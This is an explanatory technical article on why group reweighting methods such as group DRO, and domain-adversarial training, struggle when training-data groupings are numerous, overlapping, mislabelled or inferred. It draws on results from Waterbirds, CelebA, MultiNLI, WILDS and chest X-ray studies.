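# Why group reweighting and domain-adversarial training are hard to extend to many, overlapping or learned groupings of training data

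## Groups, domains and the assumption of a fixed partition

Group reweighting and domain-adversarial training are families of methods for training machine-learning models on data of several kinds or from several sources. Both aim to stop a model from relying on a pattern that holds in most of its training data but fails elsewhere. Both start with a decision about how to group the training examples, and much of the difficulty in extending them comes from that decision.

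The usual way to train a classifier is empirical risk minimisation (ERM). Each training example consists of an input, such as a photograph, and a label, such as the kind of animal in it. A loss function measures how bad each prediction is, and training adjusts the model's parameters to minimise the average loss over the training examples. ERM weights every example equally and uses no information about where it came from.

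In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built a dataset called Waterbirds that makes the weakness of this procedure easy to see. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and puffins, from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear over water and 95% of the landbirds over land, so a model that looked only at the background would be right about 95% of the time.

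A shortcut is an attribute that predicts the label in training but may stop doing so once the model is deployed. This problem is also called spurious correlation, dataset bias and the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to unrelated signals. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, complain that the research communities that use these names seldom cite one another.

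The ERM objective does not discourage shortcuts. The background does not appear in the loss, as *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) points out, so training will favour it if it is easier to learn than the shape of the bird. Ordinary testing does not expose the problem either. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell stars from moons in pictures where stars always sat at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. The network learned the positions, which became apparent only when it was tested on pictures with the shapes moved, not on new pictures with the same layout. Geirhos and colleagues also describe a pneumonia classifier that had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the X-ray, and combined that with how common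 pneumonia was there.

### Groups, domains and worst-group accuracy

A grouping is a rule that assigns training examples to groups. The usual grouping for Waterbirds combines the kind of bird with the background, which gives four groups. These differ greatly in size, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land. Each image has one kind of bird and one background, so it belongs to exactly one group, which makes this grouping a partition.

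Worst-group accuracy is a model's accuracy on the group where it does worst. The rule that looks only at the background is about 95% accurate on average but has a worst-group accuracy of zero, because it gets every waterbird on land wrong.

A domain is a group treated as a separate source of data, such as one camera or one hospital; some papers call it an "environment". *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of ten datasets with realistic changes in the data between training and use, assigns every example to a domain and gives each domain its own fixed distribution of inputs and labels. The training data are a mixture of these distributions. When the model is used, the mixture may have different proportions, such as more forest photographs, or include domains absent from training, such as new cameras.

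Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, explain why it is worth recording which source each piece of training data came from. In their example, 80% of the cows photographed in one country stand on green pasture, and 90% in another. The link between cows and green is strong in both countries, but its strength varies, which suggests that the link is not part of what makes something a cow. Shuffling all the photographs together, as is common, destroys this information.

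### Two ways of using the groups

Group reweighting changes how much each group counts in the loss. With $m$ groups, $n_g$ examples in group $g$, and weights $q_g$ that add up to one, the model minimises

$$\sum_{g=1}^{m} q_g \cdot \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i),$$

where $\ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$ is the loss of a model with parameters $\theta$ on example $i$. In words, this is the sum over groups of weight times mean group loss. ERM is the special case in which each weight equals the group's share of the data, a little over 1% for waterbirds on land. With equal weights that group counts for a quarter, and each of its 56 images counts about 21 times as much as before. The background rule then fails on half of the weighted data, no better than guessing. The weights can stay fixed, or they can change during training, as in group distributionally robust optimisation (group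 DRO), which raises the weights of groups with high loss.

Domain-adversarial training leaves the weights alone and works on the representation, the internal features that a network computes from an input before it makes a prediction. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, divide the network into a feature extractor, a label predictor and a domain classifier. The last two both receive the extracted features; one predicts the label, the other the domain. The training objective is

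$$E = (\text{mean label loss}) - \lambda \cdot (\text{mean domain loss}),$$

with $\lambda$ setting the balance between the two. Training adjusts the domain classifier to make its own loss small, and adjusts the extractor, through a device called gradient reversal, to make that same loss large while keeping the label loss small. If this succeeds, the features still predict the label but no longer give away the domain. With one camera at a lake and another in a forest, water in the picture identifies the lake camera, so training pushes traces of water out of the representation. The label predictor has to manage with what is left, ideally the bird.

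Ganin and colleagues designed the method for two domains, a "source" with labels and a "target" without them. They justify it with a theorem that bounds the error on the target by the sum of the error on the source, a measure of how well a classifier can tell the domains apart, and some further terms. One of those further terms is small only if a single classifier can do well on both domains, so hiding the domain helps only when such a classifier exists.

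A third approach, invariant risk minimisation, penalises predictors whose best form differs between domains.

### What both families take as given

In their standard forms both families rest on four assumptions.

1. Every training example has a group label. Sagawa and colleagues write the training data as triples of input, label and group, with the group known during training but not in use. Ye and colleagues call the availability of this information a strong assumption, and Delzer and Bender observe that such annotations are rarely available in practice.

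2. Every example belongs to one group only. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, define disjoint subgroups that partition the training data, and the assumption remains standard in newer work on optimisation. *Distributionally Robust Optimization over Incomparable Spaces* (2026) starts from data divided into given, nonempty groups. In *A variance reduced framework for (non)smooth nonconvex-nonconcave stochastic minimax problems* (2026) a step in the derivation of the group DRO loss holds only because the groups are disjoint and cover all the data. An ordinary domain classifier has the same condition built in, since its training target is one domain per example.

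3. The groups separate the harmful pattern from the useful one. For reweighting, this means that examples where the shortcut points to the wrong label, such as waterbirds on land, should not be buried in a group where it mostly points to the right one. Crossing the attribute with the label achieves this, provided that somebody already knows or suspects what the shortcut is.

4. Each group has enough examples, both for training and for measurement. If a validation set, the held-out data used to choose settings, contained ten waterbirds on land, a single image would move the accuracy of that group by ten percentage points.

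The requirement that groups separate the two patterns applies differently to a domain classifier, whose domains have to follow the background alone. If the domains were the four combinations of bird and background, the model could hide the domain only by hiding the bird as well. Alloula and colleagues make a similar distinction between reweighting methods, which can group by attribute and label together, and methods that change the model itself, which usually group by attribute only.

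In Waterbirds, most images over water show waterbirds, so a representation that encodes the kind of bird also carries a good deal of information about the background. Training hard enough against the domain classifier would therefore remove information that the label predictor needs. Arjovsky and colleagues object more generally that the label and its real causes may be distributed differently across domains, in which case a method that makes the features look the same in every domain can enforce the wrong invariance.

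Benchmark designers can control group sizes in ways that practitioners often cannot. Sagawa and colleagues composed the Waterbirds images themselves, so they could split each kind of bird evenly between the two backgrounds in the validation and test sets. Delzer and Bender deliberately leave their validation data imbalanced, arguing that scarce medical data would be imbalanced too.

### How real groupings depart from these assumptions

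The assumption fails most simply when the data are partitioned by the wrong attribute. For example, a developer who has no record of the backgrounds in the bird photographs might use the files' time stamps to group the images into morning and afternoon. If bird and background match in 95% of the images in each group, they match in 95% of the weighted data whatever weights the groups are given. If they match in 97% of the morning images and 90% of the afternoon images, reweighting can only produce a figure between 90% and 97%, still far from the 50% at which the background would stop predicting the bird. Domain-adversarial training on the same two groups would push differences in daylight out of the representation but could leave in information about whether the background is water.

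A small regression problem from Arjovsky and colleagues illustrates the same point. A variable $X_1$ causes $Y$, with noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and $Y$ causes $X_2$, with noise of variance 1. The best linear prediction of $Y$ from both variables gives $X_2$ a coefficient of $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$. If $\sigma^2$ is 10 in one training environment and 20 in another, the coefficient is about 0.91 in the first and 0.95 in the second. Any weighting of the two environments gives a coefficient between these values, so none yields the stable rule, which uses $X_1$ alone. A rule that also uses $X_2$ is not stable because $X_2$ is an effect of $Y$, and a change in how it arises would ruin the prediction.

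According to Alloula and colleagues, developers commonly choose groups based on which annotations are available or which people they want the model to treat fairly. Both reasons are sensible, but neither ensures that the groups match the pattern the model relies on.

A dataset may also contain several shortcuts. Suppose most of the waterbird photographs come from an agency that prints its logo in the corner, so that the logo predicts the label as well as the water does. Two backgrounds, two kinds of bird and the presence or absence of the logo give eight groups, and every further yes-or-no attribute doubles the number. The rarest groups shrink much faster than the average group. The Waterbirds training set has roughly 1,100 images of waterbirds; if each shortcut failed independently for 5% of them, only about three would have neither water nor logo. Leaving an attribute out of the grouping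 keeps the groups larger, but then the weights no longer control that attribute separately.

Overlapping groups break the rule of one group per example. A photograph of a wooded lakeshore belongs to both "images with water" and "images with trees", and assigning it to only one of them is arbitrary. Making "water and trees" its own group restores a partition but creates more and smaller groups. If the image counts in both groups, it gets a weight from each, so raising the weight of "images with trees" also changes how much part of the other group counts. A domain classifier that must choose one group has no single correct answer for the image. Theorists have worked with overlap for some time. *Simple and near-optimal algorithms for hidden stratification and multi-group learning* (2021) refers to earlier research on fairness across a large, potentially infinite number of groups that may overlap,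 and requires a single predictor to meet a separate objective for each group.

There can be many domains even when every example belongs to exactly one. The datasets in WILDS include tissue slides from five hospitals, wildlife photographs from 323 cameras, code from 8,421 repositories, and molecules with 120,084 different scaffolds, the core structures that chemists use to classify them. The totals that Koh and colleagues report work out to an average of more than 90,000 examples per hospital, about 630 per camera, and fewer than four per scaffold. The mean loss on four molecules is a poor estimate of how well a model does on molecules with that scaffold. A domain classifier's task also grows from a binary choice with two cameras to a choice among 323. Some cameras may have photographed only one species, which would make the species impossible to separate from the domain on those cameras.

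Finally, the group labels may be missing, so an algorithm has to infer them. Some methods cluster the examples by their features. Another procedure, described by Delzer and Bender, trains an ordinary model first, treats its mistakes as stand-ins for the under-represented groups, and gives those examples more weight in a second round of training. If the first bird model relied on the background, its mistakes will include many waterbirds on land, but also blurred pictures and images with the wrong label. If it classified every training image correctly, there are no mistakes to use. Alloula and colleagues note that many methods that train without group annotations still require them for validation or for choosing settings.

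## Group DRO with four to six known groups

Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO on three datasets in which the partition suits the problem. Each dataset has one shortcut that researchers already knew about and had recorded for every training example. Combining each value of the shortcut with each label gives four or six groups, depending on the dataset.

Waterbirds, with its 56 waterbirds on land, is the smallest of the three datasets. In CelebA, the task is to tell blond hair from dark hair in photographs of celebrities. The shortcut is gender. According to the counts in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021), 24% of the women in the training set are blond, but only 2% of the men are. The smallest group, blond men, has 1,387 of the 162,770 images. MultiNLI consists of pairs of sentences, and the model has to decide whether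 the second sentence contradicts the first, follows from it or does neither. The crowd workers who produced the data often used words such as "never" and "nobody" in contradictions, so negation became a shortcut. The three labels, each with and without negation, make six groups. The smallest group, in which the second sentence contains a negation and follows from the first, has 1,521 of the 206,175 pairs.

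Earlier work on distributionally robust optimisation had mostly used models that could not fit all their training data. Sagawa and colleagues used large neural networks that could, and whether the group weights had any effect turned out to depend on this difference.

### The objective and the algorithm

Write $L_g(\theta)$ for the mean training loss of group $g$ under a model with parameters $\theta$. Group DRO looks for the model whose worst group loss is smallest:

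$$\min_\theta \; \max_{g} \; L_g(\theta).$$

The same problem can be written with weights $q_g$ that are non-negative and add up to one:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{q} \; \sum_{g=1}^{m} q_g L_g(\theta).$$

The two forms agree because a weighted average of the group losses cannot exceed the largest of them, and equals it when the worst group has all the weight. The second form is easier to train with. An earlier algorithm picked out the worst group at every step, and Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. Their own algorithm moves the weights gradually:

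1. Choose a group at random, each with the same probability, and draw a training example from it.
2. Compute the model's loss $\ell$ on that example and multiply the group's weight by $\exp(\eta_q \ell)$, where $\eta_q$ is a step size.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they again add up to one.
4. Change the model's parameters to reduce the loss on the example, by an amount proportional to the group's new weight.

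In practice, each step uses a small batch of examples, so several weights can change at once. Suppose a batch contains all four Waterbirds groups, each with a weight of 0.25, and their losses are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 2.0. With a step size of 1, the algorithm multiplies the weights by 1.11, 1.22, 1.35 and 7.39. It then divides the results by their sum, which gives new weights of about 0.10, 0.11, 0.12 and 0.67. If the losses stayed the same for another step, the fourth weight would rise to 0.92.

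A step size of 1 makes the change in weights easy to see, but it is larger than usual. With the step size of 0.1 that Idrissi and colleagues used, the first update would raise the fourth group's weight only from 0.25 to about 0.29. As the model improves on the fourth group, that group's loss falls and its weight grows more slowly. Sagawa and colleagues reported that group DRO increases running time by less than 5% over ordinary training.

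### Why the weights need regularisation

With the usual training settings, the ERM models classified at least 99.9% of the training examples correctly even in their worst group. On new CelebA photographs, however, worst-group accuracy was 41.1% for both ERM and group DRO. On MultiNLI, group DRO improved it by less than a point. Sagawa and colleagues describe the two methods as performing similarly in this setting, although on Waterbirds group DRO reached 76.9% and ERM 60.0%.

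The weights lose their effect because the training loss is almost zero. If the loss is zero on every training example, every $L_g$ is zero, and so is any weighted sum of them. The weights stop changing, since $\exp(0) = 1$, and so do the parameters. Both a model that recognises birds and one that relies on the background and has memorised the 56 exceptions would minimise the objective.

Idrissi and colleagues explain why weighting examples does not change the final linear classifier when a straight boundary can separate the classes, even though the usual classification losses approach zero without reaching it. In this case, logistic regression without regularisation converges to the boundary farthest from the nearest examples on either side. Giving an example more weight does not move it closer to the boundary, so training converges to the same classifier under any positive weights.

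Regularisation, which limits how closely a model can fit its training data, restores the influence of the weights. Sagawa and colleagues tried a much stronger penalty on large parameters, up to 10,000 times the usual value for Waterbirds. They also tried early stopping, ending training after one pass through the image data or three passes through MultiNLI. The table gives worst-group test accuracy in per cent, with ERM first and group DRO second.

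| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual settings | 60.0 / 76.9 | 41.1 / 41.1 | 65.7 / 66.4 |
| Strong parameter penalty | 21.3 / 84.6 | 37.8 / 86.7 | no benefit |
| Early stopping | 6.7 / 86.0 | 25.0 / 88.3 | 66.0 / 77.7 |
| Best settings from a wider search | 63.7 / 91.4 | 47.8 / 88.9 | 66.4 / 77.7 |

A regularised model cannot fit every training example, so the objective determines which ones it fits. With the strong penalty, the ERM model for Waterbirds got 97.6% of the training images right on average but only 35.7% in its worst group. Group DRO got 97.5% right in its worst group. The penalty also narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy, so most of this advantage carried over to new images. With early stopping, group DRO's average test accuracy was about half a point to three points lower than ERM's.

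The early-stopping row overstates the benefit of group DRO because early stopping made ERM worse on the image data. The wider search is a fairer comparison. Idrissi and colleagues later narrowed the gap further by trying 50 combinations of settings for each method and keeping the one with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data. Their ERM models reached 85.5% on Waterbirds and 79.7% on CelebA, compared with 87.1% and 86.9% for group DRO. On MultiNLI the difference remained large, at 67.6% against 78.0%. Much of the improvement on the two image datasets therefore came from settings chosen using group labels.

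### Where the partition enters

Group DRO prepares the model for any mixture of the training groups, so the partition determines which changes in the data it covers. A test set made up entirely of waterbirds on land is one such mixture. If every waterbird on land in the test set were a pelican, the data within the group would have changed, and a low worst-group loss in training would not guarantee a low loss on the test set. Sagawa and colleagues chose this limited set of mixtures on purpose. Other forms of distributionally robust optimisation allow any distribution close enough to the training data, which can make models too pessimistic by preparing them for implausible cases.

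Group DRO also assigns one weight to each group. All 56 photographs of waterbirds on land share a weight, so the algorithm can raise it for the whole group but cannot weight a clear photograph differently from a mislabelled one.

Sagawa and colleagues adjusted each group's training loss for its size, because the smallest Waterbirds group overfit far more than the largest. Even with the strong penalty, the gap between training and test accuracy was 15.4 percentage points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. They added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in the group and $C$ is a constant chosen on validation data. With $C = 2$, the best value in their Waterbirds experiment, this adds about 0.27 to the loss for the group of 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the group of 3,498 landbirds on land. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6%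 to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose by about one point. At $C = 4$, the smaller Waterbirds groups improved at the expense of the larger ones.

The adjustment depends on how the data is divided into groups. Splitting the landbirds on land at random into 62 groups of about 56 would not change the images, but it would give each new group the same addition as the waterbirds on land.

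Finally, developers use the groups to choose among trained models. They compare worst-group accuracy on validation data to decide when to stop training and how strong the penalty should be. When Idrissi and colleagues chose models by average validation accuracy instead, group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell by 14.9 points, averaged over four datasets. Every other method they tested lost at least ten points. By comparison, group DRO's average lead over the best method that used no group labels in training was 4.3 points. The researchers conclude that group labels matter most for model selection and less during training.

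### Imperfect groups and the cost of having more

In an appendix, Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO with groups that were only roughly right. They repeated the CelebA experiment, replacing the gender labels with a label for whether the person is wearing lipstick. They also added four attributes that were not shortcuts: glasses, smiling, a double chin and an oval face. Five yes-or-no attributes and two hair colours give 64 groups. The model's worst-group accuracy on the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% for group DRO with the correct groups and 37.8% for ERM.

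This is a good result for a partition with sixteen times as many groups as necessary. But lipstick is closely related to gender in these photographs, so the 64 groups still separated most of the harmful pattern from the useful one. A partition by an attribute unrelated to the shortcut would be a harder test. The experiment also both substituted an attribute and made the groups smaller, so it cannot show how much each change contributed to the eight-point loss.

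Theory gives another reason to expect difficulty with many groups. Sagawa and colleagues prove a bound on how far their algorithm is from the best possible worst-group loss after $T$ steps. Leaving out constants that describe the loss function and the size of the model's parameter space, the bound grows as

$$m\sqrt{\frac{\log m}{T}}$$

for $m$ groups. The factor $m$ comes from the way the algorithm samples. It draws from one group at a time, so each group turns up only once in $m$ steps on average. To make up for this, the analysis multiplies each observed loss by $m$, which makes the estimates much noisier. Reaching a given error $\epsilon$ takes on the order of $m^2 \log m / \epsilon^2$ samples, and going from 4 groups to 64 multiplies that number by 768.

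Better sampling removes one factor of $m$. *Stochastic Approximation Approaches to Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) gives two algorithms that need about $m \log m / \epsilon^2$ samples. One draws an example from every group at each step. The other draws a single example per step and chooses the group with a method for multi-armed bandits, problems in which a learner must decide which of several options to try next. Going from 4 to 64 groups then multiplies the number of samples needed by 48. No algorithm can do much better in the worst case, because the lower bound is proportional to $m/\epsilon^2$.

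In the worst case, the groups have nearly equal losses, which makes it hard to tell which is worst. *Beyond Minimax Rates in Group Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Nguyen, Mehta and Guzmán, 2024) studies problems where, for any model, at most $\beta$ groups have clearly higher losses than the rest. Its algorithm draws examples from every group to identify these few, then concentrates on them. For small $\epsilon$, the main term in the number of examples needed depends on $\beta$ instead of the total number of groups, apart from logarithmic factors. If at most five of 64 groups are ever clearly worse than the others, this could save most of the examples.

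These results assume a convex loss, in which every local minimum is a global minimum, and neural networks do not have this property. Most also assume that the learner can draw unlimited new examples from any group, but Waterbirds has only 56 waterbirds on land. Zhang and colleagues analyse groups with fixed amounts of data, though again only for convex losses. They obtain a nearly optimal rate for each group up to a size equal to the square of the smallest group's size, which would be 3,136 in Waterbirds.

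### Fixed weights and simple balancing

A simpler alternative to group DRO is to give every group the same fixed weight, which Sagawa and colleagues did by sampling each group with equal probability. Fixed weights came fairly close to group DRO on Waterbirds (88.0% against 91.4%) and CelebA (83.3% against 88.9%). On MultiNLI they reached 64.8%, below ERM's 66.4% and far below group DRO's 77.7%.

Sagawa and colleagues also prove that, for convex losses and under mild conditions, some set of fixed weights reproduces the group DRO solution, although finding those weights is as hard as solving the original problem. For non-convex losses, such weights may not exist. Suppose there are two examples and three possible models. The first model has losses of 0 and 1 on the two examples, the second has losses of 1 and 0, and the third has a loss of 0.6 on both. Group DRO would choose the third model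 because its worst loss is 0.6, while the worst loss of each of the others is 1. Any weighted average would favor one of the first two, because at least one of them has a weighted loss of 0.5 or less.

Idrissi and colleagues compared group DRO with equal weighting and with an even simpler method, which discards examples at random until every group is as small as the smallest. On Waterbirds, this method kept only 224 of 4,795 images but reached a worst-group accuracy of 89.1%, compared with 87.6% for equal weighting and 87.1% for group DRO. On CelebA, it kept about 3% of the images and reached 85.6%, compared with 86.9% for group DRO. The differences on both datasets were within the variation between runs.

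Discarding data also avoids the zero-loss problem, because it can remove the examples nearest to the boundary and so change the final classifier even without regularisation. When Idrissi and colleagues allowed only weak regularisation, discarding data lost 1.5 points on average, while equal weighting lost 12 and group DRO lost 10.3. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) shows theoretically that, for classifiers that maximise the distance to the nearest examples, discarding data to balance the groups reduces worst-group error when extreme values are common in the data.

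On MultiNLI, again the exception, group DRO reached 78.0%, against 69.6% for equal weighting and 68.9% for balancing by discarding data. Only about 7% of the training pairs contain one of the negation words, so a model must learn much else besides negation to do well. Equal weighting raises the share of pairs with negation to half and makes each pair in the smallest group count about 23 times as much. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that this is too strong a correction for a mild shortcut, and that group DRO does better because it can use less extreme weights. This is a conjecture, but it fits the earlier failure of fixed weights on the same data.

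### Retraining only the last layer

Given the good results with 224 images, it is unclear how much of the network needs correcting. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained ordinary ERM models on Waterbirds and tested them on birds against a plain grey background. A model with a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on the normal test images reached 93.7% on the grey ones. For another model, which had never seen a waterbird on land or a landbird on water, accuracy rose from 38.4% to 94%. Both networks had learned to recognise the birds, but their final predictions relied too much on the background.

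Kirichenko and colleagues built a method called deep feature reweighting (DFR) on this finding. They train the whole network with ERM, then freeze the earlier layers and fit a new last layer on a small set with equal numbers from each group. When they fitted the new layer on a balanced part of the validation data, DFR reached 92.9% on Waterbirds, 88.3% on CelebA and 74.7% on MultiNLI. They list 91.4%, 88.9% and 77.7% for group DRO.

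DFR needs no group labels for the main training set, but it still relies on the partition because the smallest group limits the size of the balanced set. The second stage worked less well with reused training images than with new ones. The network may already have memorised the rare training examples, which would make them a poor guide to how it handles new images.

The method also depends on ERM having learned the useful features. The Waterbirds networks had a head start because they were pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In a test without such pretraining, Kirichenko and colleagues put a handwritten 0 or 1 above a picture of a car or truck. They could accurately recover the vehicle type from the network's features when the digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of cases, but not when it always matched. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness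 to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) applied DFR to medical data and found that it can improve performance on the worst group but remains susceptible to shortcuts. The representation still contains the background, and only the last layer limits its use.

### Where group DRO does worse than ordinary training

A group can have a high loss without needing more weight in training. Piratla, Netrapalli and Sarawagi (2021), in *Focus on the Common Good*, trained a simple linear classifier on three groups, two with 450 examples and one with 100. They mislabeled 20% of the examples in one of the large groups, and group DRO ended up training only on that group.

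With a fifth of its labels flipped at random, the noisy group has an average loss of about 0.5 under the standard classification loss, even with the best possible predictions. The other two groups can have losses close to zero. The update rule therefore increases the noisy group's weight relative to the others at every step, although further training on it cannot help. Piratla and colleagues propose choosing the group whose update would most reduce the average loss over all groups. This lowered the worst group's test loss from 0.35 to 0.25 in the noisy example. In their experiments, their method reached 88.9% on Waterbirds and 90.0% on CelebA, compared with 85.0% and 86.1% for group DRO. The two methods were about equal on MultiNLI.

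Other remedies still focus on high losses but limit the influence of any single group. Zhang and colleagues minimise the average loss of the $k$ worst groups instead of the loss of the single worst group. They also describe minimax regret optimisation, which subtracts from each group's loss the lowest loss any model could achieve on that group. In the noisy example, this would remove the 0.5 of loss that no training can eliminate.

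Piratla and colleagues also compared group DRO with ERM in five evaluations on datasets from WILDS. Group DRO did worse in four:

| Dataset and measure | ERM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17, tumour detection: average accuracy at new hospitals | 70.3% | 68.4% |
| PovertyMap, wealth from satellite images: worst correlation, familiar countries | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| PovertyMap: worst correlation, new countries | 0.45 | 0.39 |
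| FMoW, land use from satellite images: worst-region accuracy | 32.3% | 30.8% |

Several of these differences are small compared with the variation between runs. On Camelyon17, for instance, the standard deviation was more than six points for both methods. The table is stronger evidence that group DRO does not help on these datasets than that it hurts. In the fifth evaluation, on toxic online comments, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 56.0% to 70.0%.

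How the groups were defined helps explain the pattern. In the three datasets where group DRO did worse, Piratla and colleagues grouped examples by domain alone, such as by hospital, rather than by domain and label together. A shortcut would therefore not necessarily give the right answer in one group and the wrong answer in another. Most of the evaluations also used domains absent from training, and a new hospital may not resemble any mixture of the old ones. For the toxic comments, as for Waterbirds, the groups combined a known attribute with the label, and the test used the same kinds of groups as training.

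### Tests in 2026

Group DRO and DFR are still standard baselines, and recent work has tested them with less data and against methods that use other kinds of information. In an April 2026 study, Delzer and Bender applied both to a version of the CelebA hair-colour task with 1,000 images for training and validation combined. The rarest group had 8 training images and 2 validation images, and 2 validation images are too few to choose a stopping point or a penalty reliably. A balanced set for DFR drawn from those training images would contain 32 images, 8 from each of the four groups.

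Across their five image datasets, Delzer and Bender found that methods based on explanations of the model's decisions generally did better than group DRO and DFR. The most consistent was counterfactual knowledge distillation, which makes small changes to an image until the model's prediction changes, has a person or a second model check whether the true label has changed too, and adds the misleading cases to the training data. An important difference from the original experiments is that Delzer and Bender used group DRO to correct models already trained with ERM, whereas Sagawa and colleagues used it from the start of training on the task. Delzer and Bender also note that some of CelebA's attribute labels are wrong, which matters because group DRO can give a few examples a great deal of weight.

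*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) replaces group labels with edits to the images, such as a new background behind the same bird. Training on edited images teaches the model that the background does not affect the label. When the system could choose from exact editing operations that match each benchmark's shortcuts, its results on Waterbirds were better than those of group DRO, DFR and the other methods that use group labels. Such operations are available for Waterbirds because its designers assembled the images from separate birds and backgrounds. With edits made entirely by generative models, the system outperformed ERM on five of six benchmarks but did worse than with the exact edits.

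## The same data partitioned fifteen ways

Researchers who get good results from group DRO usually build the groups around a shortcut they already know. Developers more often start by noticing that the model does worse for one set of people or one source of images, and the natural response is to group the data the same way. Alloula and colleagues tested how well this works by changing the grouping while keeping the data and training methods fixed.

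### A performance gap with a hidden cause

Their experiment imitates a problem in medical imaging, where models that diagnose disease from chest X-rays often do better for one sex than for the other. Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023), in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias for Chest X-ray*, tried the obvious remedies on two public datasets, NIH and CheXpert. On the NIH data, models looking for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) did better on men whether women made up none, half or all of the training set. Breast tissue can leave the lungs underexposed in an X-ray, so Weng and colleagues also cropped the lower two fifths from every image, but the gap remained. On CheXpert, models looking for the same disease did better on women, which would be hard to explain by anatomy.

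Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Slicing Through Bias*, searched for the cause without choosing groups in advance. They clustered the images by the model's internal features and compared the clusters where it did best and worst. These clusters differed in how many patients had a chest drain, a tube used to treat pneumothorax. The models gave higher probabilities of disease to images with a drain, whether or not the patient had pneumothorax. In CheXpert, 23.0% of men without the disease had a drain, compared with 14.7% of women, so relying on drains led to errors at different rates for the two sexes. When they made drains equally common among the men and women in the test data, the performance gap was no longer statistically significant.

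They ran this check for drains only. For another lung condition, atelectasis, they suspect that heart-monitor cables explain the performance gap between clusters. Among patients without the condition, cables appeared in 95% of the images they labelled from the worst cluster and 10% of those from the best. They did not balance the test data for cables, so this explanation remains a hypothesis.

### Eight kinds of example

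Alloula and colleagues reproduced this situation with three yes-or-no attributes: the label $Y$, a shortcut $A$ and a second attribute $S$, which stands in for the patient's sex. Each attribute splits the training data in half. $A$ matches $Y$ in 95% of the examples with $S=0$ and in 80% of those with $S=1$. They selected or altered examples from four datasets to produce these proportions.

| Dataset | Label $Y$ | Shortcut $A$ | Second attribute $S$ |
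|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, handwritten digits | even or odd | black or white background | red or green digit |
| CheXpert, chest X-rays | fluid around the lungs | pacemaker | sex |
| CelebA, celebrity photographs | blond hair | perceived gender | smiling |
| Civil Comments, online comments | toxic | mentions gender | mentions religion |

In the test data all eight combinations of $Y$, $S$ and $A$ are equally common, so $A$ does not predict $Y$. For digits, the accuracy of ERM models fell from 94.3% on validation data, which had the training proportions, to 69.8% on the balanced test data. For X-rays, it fell from 89.8% to 65.9%.

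A developer with only the validation data would probably have blamed the wrong attribute, $S$. A model that used only the shortcut would be right on 95% of validation examples with $S=0$ and 80% of those with $S=1$, but its accuracy would be 87.5% for both values of $A$. The ERM models' validation accuracy also differed more across $S$ (by 2.9 to 11.6 percentage points) than across $A$ (by 0.5 to 5.8 points) in every dataset.

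Alloula and colleagues trained 306 models with ERM and four methods that use groups. Group DRO and resampling, which draws equally from every group, are reweighting methods. The other two change the model. DomainInd gives each group its own final classifier on top of shared features. CFair, a relative of domain-adversarial training, uses an adversarial loss to make the features of examples with the same label look alike in every group.

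The reweighting methods used fifteen groupings:

- $A$, $Y$ or $S$ alone;
- the combinations $(A,Y)$, $(S,Y)$ and $(Y,S,A)$;
- two groups, one where $A$ matches $Y$ and one where it does not;
- the $(A,Y)$ groups and the $(S,Y)$ groups, each split at random into halves;
- four completely random groups;
- five versions of $(A,Y)$ with errors in 1% to 50% of the group labels.

### Grouping by the visible gap

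Grouping by $S$ gave worse performance than ERM on the balanced test data in 10 of 16 experiments, one for each pairing of method and dataset. Alloula and colleagues report no effect in another four and leave the other two out of their count. The next table shows how the reweighting methods affected the accuracy gap between the two values of $S$, which a developer would have been trying to close. It gives the accuracy for the worse-off value and the size of the gap, averaged over the four datasets and both methods.

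| Grouping | Worst accuracy across $S$ | Gap across $S$ |
|---|---|---|
| None (ERM) | 0.705 | 0.064 |
| Four random groups | 0.693 | 0.075 |
| $S$ | 0.694 | 0.072 |
| $(S,Y)$ | 0.699 | 0.074 |
| $A$ | 0.696 | 0.074 |
| Whether $A$ matches $Y$ | 0.772 | 0.040 |
| $(A,Y)$ | 0.779 | 0.032 |
| $(Y,S,A)$ | 0.792 | 0.020 |

Grouping by $(A,Y)$, which ignores $S$, halved the gap across $S$. Grouping by $S$ itself did no better than grouping at random.

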